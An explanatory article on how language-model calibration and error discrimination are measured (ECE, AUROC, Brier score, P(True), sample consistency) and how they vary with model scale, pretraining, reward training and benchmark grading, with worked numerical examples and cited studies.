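# How calibration and error discrimination change with model scale and capability

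## What calibration and error discrimination measure

A language model's wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so anyone who relies on the model's answers wants a confidence signal. This is a number, obtained from the model, that estimates the chance that an answer is right. Calibration is how closely that number matches accuracy. If a signal is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Error discrimination is how well the number ranks right answers above wrong ones. A signal can have either property without the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that accuracy alone is not enough, because two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one flags its errors.

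A model's scale covers its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Its capability is how well it performs on tasks, usually measured by accuracy. Capability rises with scale, but parameter count is a poor measure of capability. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 58.6% accuracy, and the older Llama 2 with 70 billion averaged 58.3%.

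In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training methods that include supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can be based on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or, in areas such as mathematics and code, on whether the output is correct.

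### Four confidence signals

**Token probability** is the signal closest to the model's own machinery. At each step the network gives every token $y$ in its vocabulary a score, called a logit and written $L(y)$ here, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y) = \frac{\exp L(y)}{\sum_z \exp L(z)}$$

On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer letter. For a longer answer, the confidence is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $n$-th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens.

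Token probabilities are harder to interpret as confidence when answers are free-form. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, observe that these probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording. If a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording can have a low probability even when the claim itself is not in doubt. The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt before them. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

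**P(True)** avoids the paraphrase problem by turning the judgement into a choice between two labels. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had the model answer a question, such as who the first US president was. They then gave it a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)", so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" no longer compete for the same probability. One weakness is that models tend to rate their own samples as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on short-answer tasks and less on long ones.

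**Stated confidence** is a probability that the model writes out. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, to follow its answer with a figure or a phrase. When asked for 952 − 55, for example, it might write 897 and then "61%" or "medium". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) prompted chat models for a guess and a probability without this extra training, partly because many commercial models do not expose token probabilities. Stated confidence needs only text, so it is the easiest signal for an ordinary user to get, but it can carry almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) asked a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, trivia questions with a plain request for a percentage. The model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right.

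**Sample consistency** requires asking the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, define it as the share of $K$ samples $a_1, \dots, a_K$ that agree with the most common answer $\hat a$:

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

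Agreement between answers has to be judged by meaning rather than wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France that puts probability 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". Counting each string separately would suggest real doubt, but the first two answers mean the same thing and together have probability 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues group answers using a smaller language model that checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question. They then compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread that they call semantic entropy. It is 0.33 in the Paris example, compared with 0.94 for the ungrouped strings.

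Estimating confidence this way takes $K$ full runs of the model, which Del and colleagues point out is a lot of computation for reasoning models, since every sample contains a long chain of reasoning. The estimate is also coarse, because with five samples confidence can change only in steps of a fifth. A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, called a self-consistent error, gets full confidence.

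### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A signal is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 should be right. A test rarely has enough answers at any exact confidence to measure accuracy there, so researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

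Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin, and an ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Papers calculate ECE differently. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Tian and colleagues average squared gaps. Small differences between published figures therefore mean little. Within a single study, the choice of method probably has a modest effect. When Kim and Kang switched between ways of estimating ECE, the measured gap between stated confidence and token probability moved by 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text before the answer moved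 it by 0.287.

Worse, a useless confidence signal can have a perfect ECE of 0. Tian and colleagues describe a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence. Any model can get the same score by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Pooling results can also hide calibration errors. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, imagine two versions of a model, one 50% accurate and the other 70%, that both always report 60% confidence. Each version has an ECE of 0.1, but their pooled ECE is 0. Accuracy by itself also affects ECE, which complicates comparisons between weak and strong models.

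### Measuring error discrimination

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a direct reading as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Wang and colleagues count ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

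An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Only the order of the answers by confidence affects the score. Plaut and colleagues describe a model whose confidence is 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1.0, although the answers at 0.8 are always wrong.

The same model can have several AUROCs, because each one describes a particular signal under particular conditions. In Cacioli's test of Gemma 3 4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the entropy of the model's first-token probabilities had one of 0.701. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for a score based on ten samples, but that score counts how many samples were correct, so it can't be computed without already knowing the answer. Kim and Kang raised the average AUROC of token probability from 0.568 to 0.757 on identical answers by changing the prompt. A claim that larger models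 discriminate better is therefore hard to interpret unless the signal and the prompt stay the same across sizes.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that on average a model gets its best score by reporting the true probabilities, so it can't get the best score by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. However, a change in the Brier score does not show whether calibration or error discrimination changed.

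### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Fifty answers have confidence 0.9, and 40 of those are right. The other fifty have confidence 0.6, and 25 are right. Each group is overconfident by 0.1, so

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.8-0.9| + \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.5-0.6| = 0.10$$

AUROC compares each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 40 × 25 = 1,000 of them. Another 40 × 10 + 25 × 25 = 1,025 are ties and count half. The AUROC is therefore 1,512.5 / 2,275, or about 0.66.

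Subtracting 0.1 from every confidence moves the groups to 0.8 and 0.5, exactly their accuracies, so ECE falls to 0. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.66. The Brier score falls only from 0.215 to 0.205, because most of it came from right and wrong answers sharing the same confidence, which subtraction doesn't change. The table adds two other possible confidence signals for the same 65 right and 35 wrong answers. One gives every answer 0.65. The other separates right from wrong better, giving 0.95 to 60 answers (57 right) and 0.2 to 40 (8 right). The last two columns assume that a user sends every answer with confidence below 0.7 to an expert.

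| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Answers sent to the expert | Errors caught, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.66 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 and 0.5, after subtracting 0.1 | 0 | 0.205 | 0.66 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.65 throughout | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 | 100 | 35 |
| 0.95 and 0.2, better separated | 0 | 0.093 | 0.90 | 40 | 32 |

In practice researchers rescale with a fitted rule instead of subtracting a constant. The best-known rule is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method. It divides all the logits $z$ by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

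$$\hat q = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 sharpens them and raises it. Researchers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct answers on a held-out set of labelled examples. Changing $T$ does not affect which option ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. On an image classifier with 110 layers, adjusting this one parameter reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

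For a two-way signal such as P(True), temperature scaling does not change the ranking of the answers. With more than two options, the rescaled top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options, so some answers can change rank, but the method is not designed to improve the ranking. A single temperature also cannot always produce perfect calibration. In the example above, it would move 0.6 towards 0.5 but never reach it. Platt scaling, an older related method, multiplies the log-odds of each confidence by one number and adds another. Multiplying by 0.77 and adding −0.31 changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.5, and leaves AUROC at 0.66.

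### What each is worth to someone who checks answers

Calibration lets the user with the expert choose a threshold from the confidence numbers alone. Plaut and colleagues note that a calibrated model that answers only when its confidence exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. Suppose the user can tolerate 15% errors and accepts any answer with confidence above 0.85. Under the original confidences, the answers at 0.9 pass, although 20% of them are wrong. Under the corrected confidences, no answers pass and the expert sees them all, as the user's tolerance requires.

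If some labelled answers are available, they can be used to set a confidence threshold below which a poorly calibrated model abstains. Plaut and colleagues did this with 20 labelled questions for chat models whose token probabilities were badly calibrated, and the models' scores improved substantially under rules that penalised wrong answers. But a threshold or a temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction tasks, where its median accuracy was 21%. Its stated confidence was then too low on a different set of tasks, where median accuracy was 65%.

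Discrimination determines which errors the expert sees. If every answer has a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.6, the expert checks the 50 answers at 0.6 and finds 25 of the 35 errors. The other ten errors have the same 0.9 confidence as 40 correct answers, so rescaling cannot separate them. With the better-separated signal in the table's last row, the expert finds 32 errors in only 40 checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, since users cannot tell from a ranking how far to trust a particular answer. That is fair for someone reading a single answer, but someone with a fixed number of expert hours depends more on the ranking and can use a small labelled sample to set the threshold.

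### Three questions about scale

Studies of larger and more capable models can therefore measure three different things: whether calibration improves, whether discrimination improves, and how many errors still carry high confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

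Good calibration and improved discrimination do not guarantee that a smaller share of errors will have high confidence. If the corrected signal from the example is extended to 1,000 answers, there are 350 errors, and a threshold of 0.7 misses the 100 that have confidence 0.8. A more capable model, also perfectly calibrated, might give 900 answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other 100 a confidence of 0.6. It would make 85 errors, and the same threshold would miss 45 of them. AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.70 and the number of missed errors falls by more than half, but their share of all errors rises from 29% to 53%. A user worried about the total harm from bad answers would focus on the number of missed errors, but their share matters more to someone deciding whether confidence is still a good way to find the errors that remain.

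## Theory: why next-token training gives calibrated models and reward training need not

A base model gets no feedback on its confidence during pretraining. It only learns to predict text, by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a question $x$ followed by the answer $y$ in the training text, this loss is

$$\ell = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The loss is small if the model gave the actual answer a high probability. Since the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, the losses on single tokens add up to the loss on the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that minimising this loss produces calibrated confidence as a by-product, even for answers that can be worded in many ways.

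In their argument, they measure the model's confidence by how consistent its sampled answers are when grouped by meaning. The model counts as right if the largest group matches the reference answer.

### Miscalibration costs prediction loss

Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on every question in a set, but only 60% of those answers are right. If each question has two possible answers, the average loss is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$. Lowering the 70% to 60% on every question reduces the loss to 0.673. The model can do this by learning to lower the top answer's probability whenever it is 70%, which requires no new facts.

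In general, such a rule multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by a factor $e^\tau$ and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $g$ is the model's confidence and $a$ its accuracy at that confidence, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\left(e^{\tau} g + 1 - g\right) - \tau a$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $g - a$, the calibration gap. A slightly negative $\tau$ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly positive $\tau$ lowers it if the model is underconfident. The curve is convex, so when $g = a$ no value of $\tau$ lowers the loss. In the example, the best factor is 9/14, or about 0.64.

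Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for any way of grouping answers. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, chosen separately for each confidence level, would lower its expected loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these adjustments could lower its expected loss only slightly.

The proof does not show that pretraining finds the adjustments, so Nakkiran and colleagues borrow an assumption from earlier work on calibration, that pretraining leaves no "easy wins". This means that if the network could easily learn an adjustment that lowers the loss, it will have learned it. The assumption is fairly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. An earlier theorem partly supports it by showing that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the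 best network of a slightly larger size can't use them to lower its loss. But real training may not find that best network.

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found to be severely overconfident are also normally trained with cross-entropy, so cross-entropy alone does not explain why language models are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text starts to rise, while developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often continue training as the held-out loss gets worse. On this account, those classifiers are overconfident because they are no longer near the minimum of the held-out loss.

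### The model has to predict its own answers

The adjustment applies to whole answers, but the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to change the probabilities of several first tokens, including those that open "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". It can only get these changes right if it can estimate, before writing anything, how likely its answer is to mean Paris.

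Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the network can compute the probability of its top answer at every point while writing, a small additional circuit can turn its ordinary next-token probabilities into the adjusted ones. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but it is still a conjecture that training would also learn it easily.

Their full claim is therefore a conjecture with one proved link and two partly supported ones. A base model should be calibrated over meanings wherever it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. The questions must also resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

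The conjecture predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It does not predict good calibration for chain-of-thought answers, where the model writes out its reasoning first, because on a hard problem the model usually cannot predict its final answer before doing the reasoning. Nor does it predict good calibration for models trained on rewards, because the link between calibration and loss depends on the loss being cross-entropy or something similar.

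### Tests on base and instruct models

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with roughly 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared base models with instruct models, the post-trained versions that follow instructions. They used two mathematical datasets, GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level problems. The other two datasets were TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which has hard factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematical datasets, with a chain of thought. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the researchers drew 50 samples per question.

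Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Asking for full sentences made little difference. The theory predicts this, because the wording of an answer should not matter if the model can predict its meaning.

With a chain of thought, the same base models became underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K the most common final answer was almost always right, but many individual samples contained reasoning errors, so the share of samples that gave that answer was much lower than its accuracy. Instruct models were often miscalibrated in all three styles, usually through overconfidence.

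The training objective seems to matter more than whether a model has been post-trained. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and a third trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one lineage at one size, but it avoids many of the differences between model families.

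They also tested the self-prediction condition directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the original model would give. They did this for five model sizes and three answer styles, giving 15 cases. Calibration was worse where the predictions were worse, which was mainly in the chain-of-thought cases but also when the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered in sentences. Scale may therefore matter at the bottom of the range, where a model may be too weak to predict its own answers. This is only modest evidence for the mechanism, because there are just 15 cases and they mostly divide by answer style.

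Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the base models they tested without a chain of thought. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. The theory gives no reason to expect a correlation, because none of its conditions involves model size. Earlier studies, however, including one by Kadavath and colleagues, found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is a token probability.

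Accuracy limits how large an overconfident model's calibration error can be. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence has a calibration error of 1 minus its accuracy, the maximum for an overconfident model with that accuracy. As accuracy rises, this maximum falls, so calibration error can shrink even if the model's self-knowledge has not improved. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond this effect.

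The theory also doesn't predict error discrimination. Its adjustments depend only on the model's confidence, so they cannot improve a model that gives every answer 65% and is right 65% of the time, even though that model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What a reward for correct answers changes

Consider a large set of questions that a model cannot tell apart. On each of them the model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, and A is in fact right on 70% of them. Training can change only $q$, the probability that the model answers A. The prediction loss and the expected reward, with one point for each right answer, are

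$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q), \qquad R(q) = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

| Probability of answering A | Prediction loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.70 |

The loss is lowest when the model answers A 70% of the time, whereas the reward is highest when it always answers A. Reward training therefore raises the accuracy of a single sample from 58% to 70%, which helps anyone who asks only once. But the model has learned nothing about which questions have the answer B. Its most common answer is still A, and is right just as often as before. Sample consistency rises from 70% to 100%, so the 30% of answers that are wrong are now self-consistent errors.

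Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the general rule. If a single output has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward always produces it. In practice developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal probability of an output $y$ with reward $r(y)$ is

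$$p_\beta(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This makes the model favor A more strongly but still leaves B some probability. With expected rewards of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, training with a penalty of $\beta = 0.4$ raises the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.86. A weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 0.992, and ten samples will then all agree about 92% of the time, compared with 3% for the base model.

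The penalty also affects error discrimination. If we add an equal number of questions on which the model gives its top answer 95% probability and is right 95% of the time, the two groups start with confidences of 0.95 and 0.70, and the AUROC is 0.72. With $\beta = 0.4$ the confidences rise to 0.99 and 0.86. This worsens calibration but keeps the groups in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.72. Without any penalty both groups reach 1.0, and AUROC falls to 0.5. Reward training can therefore damage calibration and leave discrimination intact, or destroy both, depending on how far it goes. Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty for models that write long chains of thought.

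In training on automatically checked answers, any mixture of correct responses to a question earns the full reward, as Dymetman points out, so the reward does not favour variety. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that every optimal solution puts all its probability on one correct response unless something in the objective preserves variety. This is too strong for questions with several correct responses. Dymetman argues that real models still tend to collapse onto a few outputs when the penalty is weak, because a network that cannot avoid every wrong output can gain more reward by concentrating on a few reliable ones.

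Ma and colleagues also prove that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is already overconfident. If the model tends to be more confident on correct responses, a small training step towards higher accuracy raises its confidence further.

The result depends on what the reward measures. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score for the model's stated confidence $c$. In a simple form, the model gets one point for a right answer, minus the squared difference between $c$ and the outcome. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

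$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

This is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. In the example, answering A with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while claiming 100% earns 0.40. Answering B with 30% confidence, which is its true chance of being right, earns only 0.09, so the reward does not favor a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to predict. The best policy still answers A every time, so its sample consistency is 100%. The same model would therefore look well calibrated if measured by its stated confidence and badly calibrated if measured by its sample consistency.

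### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a calibrated base model must make some mistakes. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

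Repeated sampling can expose such errors. If a calibrated model has no information about a birthday, it should spread its probability over many dates, so its samples would disagree. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Someone who asked only once would have received a single date, stated confidently.

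Kalai and colleagues attribute the model's failure to answer "I don't know" to the way most benchmarks are graded. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and models, so a method that teaches a model to abstain can appear to make it worse.

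Abstaining pays only if wrong answers cost something. With a penalty of $L$ points for an error and zero for abstaining, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty has to be

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. The model in the 70/30 example should answer if the penalty is 1 point, because the expected score for answering is 0.4, and abstain if the penalty is 3 points, because that score falls to −0.2.

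*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of grading on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. In one simple remedy for errors, the model answers twice and abstains unless it judges the two answers consistent. This lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so it would look harmful on an ordinary leaderboard. But wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, which raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer carried a 1-point penalty. Disagreement between samples therefore still exposed about two-thirds of the errors of a heavily post-trained model, far from the complete collapse in the example with no penalty.

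They then told the models how abstentions and errors would be scored. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the remedy, all four had negative scores at the 75% and 90% thresholds, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the first threshold and fewer than 90% at the second. Telling the models the scoring rule didn't make them accurate at judging when they were likely to be right.

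This evidence supports the claim that grading can penalize caution, but it does not establish how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. Guessing does not by itself damage calibration, since a model could guess and attach a confidence of 10%, although right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for reporting that confidence.

### Entropy calibration in long texts

The argument for calibrated base models concerns answers whose meaning the model can predict in advance. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a different property, which matters for longer texts. They compare a model's entropy, its average surprise at text it generates itself, with its log loss, its average surprise at text written by people:

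$$H = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}[-\log p(y)], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{people}}[-\log p(y)]$$

A model is entropy calibrated if the average entropy of the text it generates equals its average log loss on human text. If its entropy is too high, its text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive. Answer calibration compares confidence with accuracy, but entropy calibration doesn't involve right or wrong answers. Because it compares averages over many texts, it gives no confidence for a particular answer and can't be used to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. A model could therefore be well calibrated on trivia questions and still become incoherent over a thousand tokens.

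The drift comes from accumulated error. In pretraining, the model predicts each token after text written by people, but when it generates, it continues its own text. One odd token makes the context unfamiliar, which makes further odd tokens more likely. Cao and colleagues capture this in a simplified setting where any token seen only once in training derails the rest of the text. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, then after training on $m$ tokens the chance of producing such a rare token at each step is proportional to

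$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, as it is for ordinary language, the exponent is close to 0 and adding data barely helps, because a larger dataset also contains more new rare items. In computer code the frequencies fall off faster, so adding data should help more.

Cao and colleagues then measured the gap between entropy and log loss in base models from four families, with about 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. In the table, an exponent of zero means that error does not change with model size, and a negative exponent means that error falls as size increases.

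| Text | Measured $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Averaged over the families, the exponent is about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose, so a model ten times as large has about 11% less error. For code it is about −0.3, so the same increase in size halves the error. The contrast between prose and code fits the theory, but it comes from only three datasets. The newer families also improve faster with size than the older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in the training data explain this, but they could not check because the developers of three of the four families have not published the details.

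These results are compatible with the idea that pretraining leaves no easy ways to lower the loss. A model whose entropy is too high could lower its prediction loss by making all its likely texts slightly more likely and all its unlikely texts slightly less likely, but this is hard to do one token at a time. Before choosing a token, the model would have to predict how much entropy the rest of the text would have after each option. Nakkiran and colleagues' condition fails for a similar reason in chain-of-thought answers, where the model cannot foresee which answer its own text will reach.

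Cao and colleagues prove that a model could become entropy calibrated without increasing its log loss if it had good predictions of this future entropy. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. The usual remedies, sampling at a lower temperature and instruction tuning, reduce entropy but increase the log loss on human text, meaning that the model covers less of the variety in what people write. After instruction tuning, the largest models had too little entropy instead of too much, although the effect of size varied between model families.

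## Comparing sizes of the same pretrained model

The theory gives little reason for calibration to depend on size, except that a very small model may be unable to predict its own answers. The most direct test compares models from one family, which share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in their number of parameters. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used Pythia, a family of eight base models designed for research. They have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and learned from the same text in the same order. However, they differ in training tokens per parameter as well as in size. According to *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), each was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

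Early evidence from image classifiers suggested that larger networks are worse calibrated. When Guo and colleagues made their networks deeper or wider, accuracy improved but calibration error rose. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that newer families of classifiers did not follow this pattern and were both accurate and well calibrated. Architecture and training can therefore matter more than size, and a trend found in one family may not hold in the next. Among early studies of language models, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that T5, one of the largest public models at the time, was accurate but poorly calibrated on question answering until its probabilities were corrected.

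### Multiple-choice questions

The claim that larger language models are better calibrated comes mainly from Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests on which another group had just reported the same trend. They also used MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and three smaller sets, including TruthfulQA.

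Each prompt labeled the possible answers with letters, and the model answered with a letter. In this format calibration improved with size in almost every case, and the largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA. Adding five solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no clear relation between accuracy and calibration error. This is only weak evidence that the size trend is more than a by-product of rising accuracy, because it compares tasks rather than sizes.

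Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse with BIG-Bench's default prompt, which doesn't label the options with letters, so the model has to write out the whole answer. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also made calibration much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples instead of 5 did not help.

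This raised the possibility that the models were only comparing the visible options, without estimating whether any one of them was right. The team therefore showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident.

### P(True) at different sizes

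The false answers in that test were options written by people, which may be easier for a model to reject than its own mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues also measured P(True) on the models' own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, math word problems, programming problems and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. P(True) improved with model size in almost all cases. They also compared each model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers whose P(True) was above 0.5. The difference grew with size, which they took as a sign that the ability to check answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

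They then had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from larger models were harder to classify as right or wrong, whichever model did the judging. P(True) still improved with size because larger models' better judgment outweighed this difficulty. This balance may change at larger sizes.

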